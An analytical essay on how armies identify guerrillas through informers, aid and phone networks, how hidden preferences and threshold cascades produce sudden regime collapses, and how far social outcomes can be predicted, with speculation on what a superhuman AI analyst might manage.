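An army fighting guerrillas has to find out which villagers are guerrillas before it can win over a village. Guerrillas wear ordinary clothes and live among people who have known them for years, so their neighbours usually know what the army's analysts are trying to find out. Kalyvas calls the army's difficulty the identification problem in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of his book on violence in civil wars. An American officer in Afghanistan told his men that two in ten of the people around them wanted to kill them, and that they had to work out which two.

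Finding the enemy is mostly a problem for the stronger side, because the weaker side hides. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the enemy. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas.

A drone can film a man digging beside a road at night, but the footage may not show whether he has a field there, which his neighbours know. Kalyvas distinguishes three sources of information: physical traces such as photographs and captured papers, force, and consent. He thinks traces are hard to interpret and of limited use in contested areas. Torture tends to produce false confessions, although he admits that hard evidence on this is lacking. That leaves the information people give willingly. In Northern Ireland, by one account he cites, informers supplied more than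 two-thirds of the authorities' intelligence on the IRA, despite the electronic equipment the British had by then.

### Why people inform

People denounce their neighbours for many reasons besides politics. In the Second World War, the Germans received accurate information that British agents passed through the Norwegian village of Telavåg. It came from a woman who had not received her share of the coffee the agents brought. The Germans burned the village and deported its men.

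Almost every community has enough grudges to produce informers, so Kalyvas concentrates on what stops them, mainly the fear of retaliation. If a man's denunciation gets his neighbour killed, the neighbour's family can denounce him to the other side. In Kalyvas's example, a villager values the death of a rival at 33 and his own life at 100. He will inform only if the chance that the rival's family gets him killed in return is below about one in three.

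This chance depends on who controls the village. Kalyvas imagines five zones, from complete government control to complete rebel control. Under complete government control, hardly anyone dares to help the rebels, and the government assumes that most denunciations are false. Where the government is dominant but the rebels still have some access, some people help the rebels, and their neighbours can report them fairly safely. Where the two sides are equally strong, many people help one side or the other, but nobody informs, because soldiers who come by day cannot protect informers at night. In the zones where the rebels are stronger, the pattern is the same with the sides reversed.

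The theory therefore predicts that killings of particular people for what they supposedly did will be common where one side is dominant but not in full control, and rare where control is evenly split. It also implies that an army gets very little information in the places it is fighting hardest to win. Direct evidence is scarce because informers keep quiet about informing. In his fieldwork in Greece, Kalyvas met several people who admitted to acts of violence, but none who openly admitted to denouncing anyone.

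Many denunciations are false, and armies rarely have the time or staff to check them. The historian Peter Hart compared the IRA's killings of supposed informers between 1916 and 1923 with British records and found that most of the victims had never informed. Yet British intelligence judged in a 1921 report that this campaign was highly effective. Kalyvas argues that people who cannot tell whether a victim was guilty tend to assume he was, as long as the killers seem to have local sources. If he is right, a superhuman analyst that identified the right people every time would spare many innocent lives, but it might not deter informers or rebels much better than the IRA did.

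Indiscriminate violence can sometimes get civilians to cooperate. In October 1941 German troops shot all 207 men in two villages in northern Greece after partisans had killed German soldiers. Men from nearby villages then set up watch posts against the partisans and handed some of them over. By 1943 the partisans were strong enough to protect villagers and to punish those who helped the Germans, and similar massacres no longer had this effect. Kalyvas concludes that indiscriminate violence works only when the other side is too weak to protect civilians.

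### A model with three players

*Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) models the problem as a game between a government, rebels and a community. The government wants to reduce attacks on its forces, and the rebels want to do as much damage as they can. The community knows who the rebels are and can tell the government anonymously.

At the start of the game, only the community knows its attitude to the government. The government then chooses how much to spend on services and on military effort, while the rebels choose how violent to be. The community sees these choices and decides whether to give the government information. The government's chance of winning control is the effectiveness of its military effort multiplied by the amount of information it receives, so without information it has no chance.

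The community informs if its dislike of government rule is smaller than the value of the services it receives plus the harm it suffers from rebel violence. Suppose its dislike is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, services are worth 2, and the government wins control 80% of the time if the community informs and never otherwise. If the rebels choose violence of 5, the community informs whenever its dislike is below 7, which is 70% of the time. The government then wins control 56% of the time, and the rebels' attacks succeed the other 44%, so the rebels' expected damage is 5 times 44%, or 2.2. If they raised violence to 8, the community would always inform, and the expected damage would fall to 1.6. If they lowered it to 2, the community would inform only 40% of the time, but the expected damage would still be only about 1.4, so the rebels do best with moderate violence.

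If the government now doubles its services to 4, people have more to lose from rebel rule, and the level of violence that best serves the rebels falls from about 5 to about 4. So even a government that cares nothing for the villagers has a reason to give them clinics. This works only if the villagers lose the clinic when the rebels take over, which in practice depends on the army. In a survey of 210 officers and officials who could approve such projects in Afghanistan, 61% said they would halt a project if local support for the insurgents grew.

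This model differs from Kalyvas mainly in assuming that tips are anonymous. His villagers keep silent because they are afraid, while the villagers in this model weigh which side would govern them better. If Kalyvas is right about a particular village, a clinic will bring in few tips until somebody can protect informants.

### Aid, dead civilians and telephones

Berman and colleagues tested their model on Iraq's 104 districts between 2004 and 2008, using data on a fund from which American commanders paid for small local projects. Districts that received more money had more attacks, but commanders spent most where they expected trouble. When they compared changes within each district from one half-year to the next, each extra dollar per resident went with about 1.1 fewer attacks per 100,000 people. Average spending was $10.56 per resident per half-year, which would imply about 12 fewer attacks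 per 100,000 people, compared with a national average of 59.

Looking at changes over time rules out permanent differences between districts, but something else that changed at the same time could still explain the result. For example, a sheikh who made peace with the Americans might have stopped the attacks and received a new well in the same month. The spending also seems to have worked better from 2007, when the United States was sending more troops. And aid does not always reduce violence. *Lessons From the Long War* (Griffiths, 2019), a review of a later book by the same three researchers, describes a study that compared Philippine villages just above and just below the poverty line used to allocate a development programme. The programme was associated with an increase of 85% to 110% in annual casualties.

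Harming civilians should have the opposite effect to providing them with services. Shaver and Shapiro (2017) summarise a study by Condra and Shapiro, which found that insurgent attacks in Iraq rose after coalition forces caused civilian casualties and fell after insurgents caused them. People may have stopped informing for the side that had harmed them, but revenge could produce the same pattern. Evidence on tips helps to separate the two explanations. According to Griffiths, the book estimates that each civilian casualty the coalition caused in Iraq in 2007 and 2008 was associated with almost one fewer tip a week.

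The book also reports that in Basra in 2006 each additional tip reduced mortar attacks by 50% and roadside bombs by 15%. The mortar figure can't have held for long, since ten tips would have cut attacks to a thousandth of their former level. It probably describes a short period when tips were rare.

In Afghanistan, people who said that Western forces had harmed them were less likely to support those forces and more likely to support the Taliban. Lyall, Shiraito and Imai studied how ethnicity affects informing. In experimental work that Shaver and Shapiro summarise, Afghans' stated approval of informing depended on the ethnicity involved in the harm described in a short story. Saying you approve of informing is much safer than doing it, so the experiment is better evidence of loyalties than of how many tips an army would receive. Contrary evidence on the effects of harming civilians comes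 from Lyall's earlier study of the war in Chechnya, which found fewer attacks from villages after Russian artillery had shelled them. This fits Kalyvas's view that terror can work against weak rebels.

Getting a tip also requires contact with the people who might give it. Griffiths, an American Special Forces officer, recalls that on his first Afghan deployment civilians could give information only by coming to the gate of the base in daylight, where anyone could see them. On his second, his unit actively collected tips and caught insurgent financiers and forgers. Lyall and Wilson blame a similar lack of contact for the poor record of mechanised armies against insurgents, since soldiers in armoured vehicles can drive past local shopkeepers and get their food and fuel from a base. They illustrate this with two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, one much more mechanised than the other,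 although the divisions served in different areas and so faced different enemies.

Mobile phones let people inform without going to a gate. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, matched 2,416 phone towers in Iraq with 168,730 attacks on coalition and Iraqi government forces. In the strictest version of their test, a district that gained about two extra towers had 10% fewer attacks the next month, although the effect faded after about two months. They then compared towers that brought a signal to new areas with towers that only added capacity, in the 120 days before and after each was switched on. New coverage reduced attacks by about 40%. (The estimate is no longer statistically significant if one counts only towers where at least 90% of the coverage was new.)

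The finding for Africa is the opposite. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided the continent into squares 55 kilometres across and found more organised violence in those with phone coverage. They argue that phones help armed groups coordinate. Shapiro and Weidmann put the increase in the chance of a recorded violent event the next year at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. They suspect part of the increase arises because journalists hear about more of the violence in places with phones, but they doubt this explains all of it. Bailard (2015) did a similar analysis of ethnic groups instead of squares and found only mixed support for the two mechanisms she tested.

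Both findings could be right. A tip is useful only to a government that can act on it, and many African governments could not send a helicopter within the hour as the Americans could in Iraq. Insurgents also disagreed about phones. *Coordination and security*, by Shapiro and Siegel, points out that insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that failed to maintain them. The Taliban ordered towers shut down at night so that villagers could not call the army. If phones did hurt the insurgents in Iraq, those insurgents misjudged their own interests for years.

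All the Iraqi results depend on the American military's log of attacks. Claver and Willmetts, reviewing the same book in Militaire Spectator, quote an estimate that 10% to 20% of attack reports had the wrong category. They also repeat the book's warning about the Afghan district of Kamdesh, where attacks fell between 2010 and 2012 because Western troops had almost entirely left and the Taliban had nobody to fight.

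### Machines instead of informants

One objection is that a superhuman AI would not need tips. It could track every phone, recognise every face and identify the members of a cell from who meets whom. Berman and colleagues assumed in their model, rather than found, that control is impossible without information from the community. If machines could supply the same information, villagers could no longer withhold it. Kalyvas wrote before almost everybody carried a smartphone, so his doubts about technical sources may be out of date.

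Shapiro and Weidmann think that tips explain most of the effect of the towers. They reason that intercepted calls help to hunt leaders who move around, which should reduce attacks across a whole district, while tips from neighbours should reduce attacks close to the tower. Attacks did fall close to the tower, and the effect was largest in Sunni areas, where informing had been most dangerous. Shapiro and Weidmann admit that they cannot test their explanation directly. Phone tracking helped American forces to kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006, and a new tower could also let an army track the local men who plant the bombs, so the evidence does not rule out surveillance as the cause.

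Machines would face the same difficulty with rare events as analysts who warn of surprise attacks. Suppose a town of 100,000 people contains 200 insurgents, and a system flags 95% of them but also 1% of everybody else. It will flag 190 insurgents and about 1,000 innocent people. An army that raided all their houses would lose many of the tips it still received. A better system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 would flag about 10 innocent people along with the 190 insurgents, and the army could do a great deal with that list.

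An AI system has to learn from examples how to identify insurgents. If it learns from the army's arrest records, and many of the people arrested were there because neighbours who wanted their land informed on them, it will learn to flag other people whose neighbours want their land. A superhuman analyst might notice this and rely on harder evidence, such as whose phone was near several bombs. But the insurgents could leave their phones at home. They could also use AI to work out from phone records who has been calling the army, which would make informing more dangerous.

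Xinjiang, in western China, is probably the best case for surveillance as a substitute for consent, but it is weak evidence on whether cameras could win control of a district where rebels can smash them at night. The Chinese authorities have combined cameras, checkpoints, phone searches and a police database with mass detention, and there have been few reports of attacks on the state since 2017. But they controlled the region before they installed most of this equipment, and no rebel army was competing for the villages. In Kalyvas's terms, Xinjiang was already a zone of complete control, where a government can watch people directly. The authorities also sent large numbers of officials to stay in people's homes, which suggests that they did not think cameras were enough.

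Gaza is a harder test because Israel watched it closely for years without governing it from inside. This surveillance did not prevent the attack of October 2023. In the war that followed, Israel found and killed most of Hamas's senior commanders, including its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar. But Israeli forces rescued only eight living hostages, while far more came home under deals with Hamas. Finding the hostages was only part of the difficulty, since guards could kill them when soldiers approached.

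### Finding rebels and settling the war

An army that finds its enemies may still not get the political result it wants. Al-Qaeda in Iraq survived the killing of its leader, Zarqawi, and its successor, Islamic State, captured Mosul in 2014. In Vietnam, the American-backed Phoenix programme tried to kill, jail or win over individual members of the communist organisation in the South. Kalyvas quotes a CIA operative's claim to have had the names of 75% of the organisation's key people. If the claim was true, that knowledge did not prevent Saigon's defeat. An article in Militaire Spectator asks whether more and better data would have changed the outcome in Vietnam, and suggests that some wars of this kind may be unwinnable whatever the data.

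Armies lack information mostly because they lack access to it, and a more intelligent strategist would remove some of the shortage. A superhuman AI could compare thousands of denunciations and discard many of the malicious ones, which human officers rarely manage. One American officer in Iraq, faced with contradictory stories from informers and their victims, protested that he was not Sherlock Holmes. The AI could also answer every call in the caller's own dialect and plan the army's response to avoid exposing the caller. But it could not protect a villager whom the rebels already suspected unless a person or machine was there at night to do it.

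Legitimacy matters less for finding rebels than people often suppose. As Griffiths stresses, an army does not need a whole town's affection, because one resident with a phone can reveal where the weapons are. An AI could probably find such a resident, or locate the weapons without one, more often than the Americans did.

A lasting settlement needs many more people to cooperate, and for much longer. The man who reported the weapons may have wanted a reward or disliked his neighbour, and neither is a reason to pay taxes to the government or risk his life in its police. An AI could advise the government on which services and concessions would win his support, but the government would have to provide them, and he would have to believe it would still be there next year.

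## Hidden preferences and sudden collapse

A villager who keeps quiet about the rebels may also be hiding what he thinks of the government. If most of the country is hiding its opposition, a ruler can look secure until the week he falls. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people publicly express a political preference that differs from their private one. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), he used the idea to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everybody yet seem inevitable afterwards.

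In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. His main enemy, Ayatollah Khomeini, privately told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador cabled London, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious."

### When a person changes sides

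In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing reputation against integrity. Each side rewards its supporters and punishes its opponents, and can do more of both as it grows. But people also dislike saying what they don't believe. They ignore which side would govern better, because one person's choice is too small to affect the outcome.

Suppose that supporting a side brings a reputational benefit of 10 times that side's share of the population, and that speaking honestly is worth 6. A man who completely opposes the government gets 10 from supporting it when everyone else does, but only 6 from joining an opposition with no members. If he expects 20% of people to join the opposition, he gets 8 either way, so 20% is his threshold for switching. By the same arithmetic, someone who privately stands halfway between the two sides switches at 50%, and someone who completely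 supports the government switches at 80%.

If everybody in this country secretly hated the government, they would all still support it in public as long as they expected fewer than 20% of the others to oppose it. A pollster who asked them openly would find no opposition. But if a speech or a rumour convinced them that 25% were about to protest, they would all join.

More discontent makes a revolution easier to start, but in this model it can't start one by itself, because discontented people still wait for each other to act. A revolution can start if people expect more others to protest, or if the penalty for dissent falls. Kuran thinks weaker repression helped set off the revolutions in France and Iran, where the Shah had given the press more freedom and opened some trials to the public. In Petrograd in 1917, food queues, locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and a march for Women's Day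 happened to fill the streets at the same time. The regiments sent to control the crowds fell apart when they met them.

### One threshold in a hundred

Kuran's model resembles an earlier one by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, which shows how much can depend on a single person. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, so his threshold is 0. Another will riot once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to a threshold of 99. The first man breaks a window, the second joins him, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

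If we replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, the first man still breaks his window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with him. Granovetter points out that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lunatic, even though the crowds differ by only one person.

He found a similar jump when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about 6. Then, at about 12.2, an increase too small for anyone in the square to notice raised the number to nearly 100.

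However, these results assume that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a chance of joining too early or failing to join on time. In their formula, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has a 45% chance of joining at each step, so the gap that stopped Granovetter's second riot would probably not stop it for long. They also simulated 100 crowds of 100 people at the critical spread of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds rioted almost unanimously and the rest did not. With randomness, the riot reached everyone within about 25 steps in nearly every crowd.

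So random behaviour by individuals can make a large crowd *more* predictable. Randomness helped much less in groups of 10, and it made crowds with too few people willing to start a riot less predictable. Riots in those crowds would otherwise have failed reliably, but a random early rioter sometimes set one off. These results come from simulations, and nobody knows which kind of crowd a real capital city contains.

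### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied his model to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Poland's communists lost a partly free election in June 1989. In East Germany, a few thousand people were marching in Leipzig on Mondays by late September, and about 70,000 came on 9 October. According to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group organised that gathering and no authority tried to crush it. Within a month the crowds had reached several hundred thousand and the Berlin Wall was open. Czechoslovakia's party leadership resigned a week after police beat student marchers on 17 November. In Romania, a crowd that Nicolae Ceaușescu had assembled to applaud him began to boo on 21 December, and he fled the next day.

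Early in 1990 the Allensbach polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected the peaceful revolution of 1989. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. Since people tend to remember having expected whatever happened, the true share may have been higher.

Some evidence of private opinion did exist. Western researchers had published surveys of how East Europeans would vote if they could, and the communist governments ran polls of their own. Every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". But knowing that people disliked communism was not enough to predict its fall, because they had disliked it for decades and the change was in how many of them expected others to act.

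The most serious rival explanation is that Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped using Soviet troops to protect these governments, as his predecessors had done in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The New York Review of Books also mentions the Polish pope and the Hungarian reformers who let East Germans escape across Hungary's border, and *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* gives that emigration equal weight with the demonstrations. Most of these causes fit Kuran's model, since they made protest safer or the governments look weaker. But Gorbachev's policy had been much the same for months before October, so it is a better explanation of why protest could succeed than of why the Leipzig crowds grew so fast. Their rapid growth makes more sense if people were responding to each other.

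The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp argues from surveys done in 1990 that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. The surveys relied on people's memories of their earlier judgements, and such memories are unreliable. But if he is right, an analyst who had calculated the protesters' true chances might have predicted smaller crowds than came.

### Armies that stopped fighting

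The same reasoning applies to soldiers. A soldier who holds his position while the units on either side run away will probably die for nothing. Suppose an army has 100 units, and each will fight only if it expects at least 60 to do so. If 30 units desert, the other 70 keep fighting. Now suppose the army loses its air support, and each unit will fight only if it expects at least 80 to do so. If 30 units desert, the remaining 70 are too few, and they all give up.

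In June 2021, American intelligence assessments that reached the press put the fall of Kabul to the Taliban six to twelve months away. On 8 July President Biden called it "highly unlikely" that the Taliban would overrun all of Afghanistan. They took their first provincial capital on 6 August. On 11 August the reported assessments were that Kabul could fall within 90 days, and it fell on 15 August. The analysts had come to expect a collapse but greatly overestimated how long it would take.

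SIGAR later concluded that the most important immediate cause of the collapse was the US decision to withdraw, agreed with the Taliban in February 2020. The United States carried out 7,423 air strikes in 2019 but only 1,631 in 2020, almost half of them in the two months before the agreement. When US contractors left in 2021, the Afghan air force could no longer maintain many of its aircraft. Some units fought until they ran out of ammunition, so their defeat can't be explained by soldiers expecting others to run. At Dawlat Abad in June 2021, the Taliban killed more than twenty commandos who had run out.

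Loss of support explains why the army was weaker, but from that alone we would expect units to fall roughly as their supplies ran out. Instead, by mid-August, cities were surrendering as news arrived that other cities had surrendered. Jalalabad gave up without a fight on the morning of 15 August, and Kabul fell the same day with thousands of troops in and around it. That pattern fits a cascade better, though President Ghani's individual decision to flee Kabul also mattered.

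The surrender deals are the most interesting rival explanation. From 2020 the Taliban used village elders and relatives to offer soldiers and officials money or safe passage if they surrendered, so some of the sudden collapse had been under negotiation for more than a year. But each deal left the neighbouring commander more exposed and more willing to make one himself. The Taliban must have learned a lot from the talks about who would fight. Although they had no satellites, they may have known more about this than the Americans did. Even so, their deputy leader, Abdul Ghani Baradar, said after Kabul fell that they had not expected such a victory.

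Syria's government fell almost as fast. By 2024 most governments assumed that President Bashar al-Assad had won his civil war. The Arab League had readmitted Syria in 2023, and Italy was sending an ambassador back. On 27 November 2024 rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that governed part of the north-west, launched an offensive towards Aleppo. They took the city in about three days, whereas Assad's forces had needed four years to win back all of it earlier in the war. The rebels took Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December.

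Assad's allies were much weaker than before, since Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had just battered the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. The rebels had also improved their training and their drones. The army fought for several days around Hama, but resistance mostly stopped after the city fell. Armed groups in the south that had made peace with the government in 2018 saw Assad losing and rose again, though they had received no new weapons that week. Some of them reached Damascus before the rebels from the north.

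These explanations are hard to separate, partly because nearly any cause can be described in Kuran's model as a change in people's thresholds. The model mainly helps explain why collapses happen so fast, and it would be easy to overrate from looking only at armies that collapsed. In February 2022, American officials feared that Russia could take Kyiv within days. They had just seen the Afghan army they had trained dissolve, but Ukraine's army fought on. Observers had overestimated the Afghan army's willingness to fight and then underestimated Ukraine's.

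### Measuring what people hide

Pollsters can estimate how many people hold a hidden opinion without asking anyone to reveal their own. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a list of, say, three politicians and report only how many they support. The other half see the same list with the ruler added. If the first group's average is 1.2 and the second's is 2.0, about 80% of people support the ruler, although the pollster can't tell which ones.

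Frye and colleagues (*Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, 2017) used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. Most of his popularity then seems to have been genuine. The gap was much larger in China, where Carter, Carter and Schick (*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, 2024) found about 90% support for the Communist Party with direct questions and between 50% and 70% with lists.

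A list experiment has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points even with 1,000 people in each half. More importantly, it measures what people think, not how many others would have to protest before they joined. Someone who dislikes the party a little and has no children may be willing to join a smaller protest than someone who hates the party but has three children.

A field experiment in Hong Kong came closer to measuring how people respond to each other. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni and colleagues asked more than a thousand students whether they planned to join the democracy march of 1 July 2016 and how many others they thought would. The day before the march, they told some of the students how many fellow students planned to go. Those who learned that more planned to go than they had thought became *less* likely to march, and those who learned that fewer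 did became more likely.

This is the opposite of what Kuran's and Granovetter's models predict. Perhaps students felt less need to go when they expected the march to be large without them. The march was a legal, annual event at which few people expected to get hurt, so safety in numbers mattered less than it did in Leipzig. *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (Kurzman 2004) reports that in surveys of other movements, including the East German one, people who expected bigger protests were more likely to take part. But those surveys did not vary people's expectations at random, so people who were already keen to protest may simply have expected bigger crowds. A strategist therefore could not be sure whether announcing a huge turnout would raise or lower attendance.

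### What better inference could overcome

Arguments about cascades often combine three claims: outsiders cannot observe people's thresholds, people do not know their own, and tiny differences decide the outcome. Greater intelligence would help more with some of these problems than with others.

A superhuman analyst could overcome much of the difficulty of observing thresholds. An officer may praise the president in every survey while moving his savings and family abroad. An AI with access to bank transfers, private messages and barracks attendance could notice this across a whole army. Officers would become more careful once they knew they were being watched, but it is harder to lie in every purchase and phone call than in a questionnaire. The Taliban's talks with Afghan commanders suggest that anyone the commanders would talk to could have learned much of this information.

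A threshold is harder to discover if the person has not yet formed it. Kurzman, who interviewed Iranians about the revolution of 1979, thinks that their preferences changed and that the revolution did not merely reveal what they already wanted. In early September 1978 the liberal politician Mehdi Bazargan still wanted a constitutional monarchy and doubted that clerics could run a government. In October he tried to persuade Khomeini to take a gradual approach, failed, and then joined him. Kurzman, who studies revolutions, cannot say what he himself would do in one, and he argues that it would have been meaningless to ask Iranians beforehand what they would do if the whole country rose up.

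But other people can sometimes predict what a person will do better than he can. A wife may know that her husband will join a march if his brother does, even if her husband swears he won't. An AI could make similar predictions from the behaviour of people like him. It would have many examples of strikes and ordinary protests, but very few of governments falling. It would also have to predict what the brother will do, and he may be waiting to see what the husband does.

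Tiny differences can decide the outcome when a country is close to the tipping point. An analyst who measured 99 of Granovetter's 100 thresholds correctly, but mistook the 1 for a 2, would forecast one rioter and see 100. Rough knowledge is enough when the country is far from that point. If the average threshold is 25, a standard deviation of 5 produces no riot and one of 20 produces a riot of nearly everyone, so the analyst only needs to tell 5 from 20. The randomness that Macy and Evtushenko studied also makes large crowds less sensitive to one person. This would help the analyst less with an army whose fate depends on a few dozen commanders, because small groups stayed unpredictable in their simulations.

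A superhuman analyst could probably have warned in early 2021 that the Afghan army would break soon after the Americans left, and might have put a high probability on collapse by the autumn. Predicting that Kabul would fall on 15 August would have required knowing what dozens of commanders would decide after hearing about each other's decisions, and what President Ghani would do that morning.

### Starting or stopping a cascade

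A strategist may not need to know when a regime will collapse. Kuran compares a revolutionary leader to an entrepreneur who knows that a new product has a market but not how large the market is. The leader needs only to sense that many people are hiding their discontent, and learns how widespread it is as the movement grows. Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations to make the Shah look finished, and told his followers to win over the soldiers instead of attacking them. Khomeini was still surprised by how quickly the Shah fell.

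A government can also stop a cascade without knowing when it would happen. It can keep the country well away from the tipping point by paying its soldiers, hiding its polls and preventing crowds from forming. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. An AI could do this far more thoroughly and test many small measures to see which worked.

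But the strategist still can't be sure what an intervention will do. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010) models a vanguard that uses violence to convince people that many others oppose the government. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may follow and another in which it certainly will not. Attempts to prevent a cascade can also backfire. The Shah's reforms were partly meant to pre-empt American criticism, but they gave his opponents room to organise. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners staged a coup to hold their country together, and its failure hastened the end of the Soviet Union.

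A patient strategist could try repeatedly to start a revolution. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance, would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But real attempts are not independent, because when one fails, the police arrest the people who were willing to go first, and the next crowd has to act without them.

Even a successful cascade may not produce the government the strategist wanted. The crowds that brought down the Shah included communists, merchants, and women with and without the veil, and many of them did not want clerical rule. The new regime later executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had risked their lives demonstrating for it.

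How much this matters depends on what the strategist wants. In April 1917 Germany let Lenin cross its territory by train because it hoped he would disrupt the Russian war effort. It could not have known whether or when he would take power, but he did that autumn, and Russia made peace the following March. Germany got what it wanted from him, but the army of the state he founded captured Berlin in 1945.

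## How far social and political outcomes can be predicted

According to the view that such cases show limits on a superhuman strategist, even a far better analyst than any Germany had in 1917 could not have foreseen Lenin's rise to power. This is hard to test with wars and revolutions because each happens only once. Researchers have learned more from things they can study by the thousands, such as songs, tweets, school grades and diplomatic cables.

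### Error that no better model can remove

Suppose an analyst wants to predict how many men from each village will join the rebels, knowing only whether the village has a road. Three villages with roads send 5, 10 and 15 men. His best prediction for each is 10, which has an average squared error of about 17, because villages that look identical to him behave differently. All of this is irreducible error, which no better model could remove given the available data. If he has seen too few villages and predicts 13 instead, the average squared error rises to about 26. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) calls the extra 9 learning error, which more cases or a better method could remove.

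Error that is irreducible "given the available data" can shrink when the analyst collects more. If he finds out that the headman of the first village hates the rebels, he can explain some of the 17. Lundberg and colleagues count error from missing variables as irreducible, since no model can use a variable it does not have. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, use a stricter idea, which they call luck. It is the error that would remain if the forecaster knew everything that anyone could know beforehand. A superhuman strategist could collect new data, so the limits reading depends on there being luck in this strict sense.

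A failed prediction does not show which kind of error caused it. Martin and colleagues contrast the roll of a die with the return of a comet. Both would look unpredictable to someone who knew nothing about orbits, but learning about orbits would let him predict only the comet. To tell such cases apart, researchers can run the same situation several times to see whether the outcome is the same, or build an artificial world about which the forecaster knows everything.

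Many of these studies report R², a score that is 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction.

### Eight versions of one music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same situation eight times. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

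The experiment measured each song's quality by the choices of people who could not see the download counts. Better songs did better on average in the eight worlds. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A song's share of downloads varied more between these worlds than between random groups of people who had chosen independently. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. This strengthened the influence of earlier visitors, and success became more unequal and harder to predict.

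The experiment shows that knowing the songs and the public's general taste is not enough to predict the charts. Salganik, Dodds and Watts went further and concluded that such markets have inherent limits on prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". This is a little too strong, because the worlds contained different people, who arrived in a different order, and someone who knew every visitor's taste and place in the queue might have predicted each chart. Real markets are probably harder to predict than the experimental ones, because they also have advertising, critics and friends who share opinions.

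The experiment also suggests why success can look obvious afterwards. Visitors who could see the download counts agreed more about which songs were good. Someone who saw only one world, as historians do, would therefore have found clear favourites and could easily have attributed their success to quality.

### Retweets before and after they start

Martin and colleagues tried to predict how often people would retweet each of 852 million tweets containing links, all from February 2015. Information about the content gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets the user's earlier tweets had received raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data. That average did almost as well as all the other variables combined. This suggests that further variables would add little, though Martin and colleagues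 acknowledge that a future variable or model might do better.

They therefore built a simulated Twitter with 7 million users, in which each tweet had a known chance of passing from one person to the next. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how infectious a tweet was and who had sent it could not predict its spread perfectly. When all tweets were equally infectious, the highest possible R² was about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15% around its average, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, because the more infectious tweets had bigger and more variable cascades. Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also made predictions much less accurate. In one version, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in estimating infectiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

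These ceilings depend on the simulation's assumption that each person passes on a tweet by chance. A real user may have retweeted something because her sister sent it, which an observer with access to her messages could have known.

Prediction becomes easier once a cascade is under way. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) covers the task of predicting whether a cascade that has reached a given size will double. About half do, so guessing is right half the time, and Martin and colleagues note the paper's claim of strong performance on this task. They object that such forecasts only predict that something will succeed tomorrow because it is succeeding today, like predicting a film's total earnings from its opening weekend. Such a forecast comes too late for a producer deciding which film to make, but a general might still find it useful. An analyst who could not predict in January which city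 would surrender first might be able to predict the second once the first had surrendered, though the general would then have days to respond instead of months.

### Six outcomes at age fifteen

The best-known test of prediction in individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 teams of researchers data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables for each family, from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. The teams could see six outcomes at age fifteen for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit, whether the household was evicted or suffered material hardship, and whether a carer was laid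 off or entered job training.

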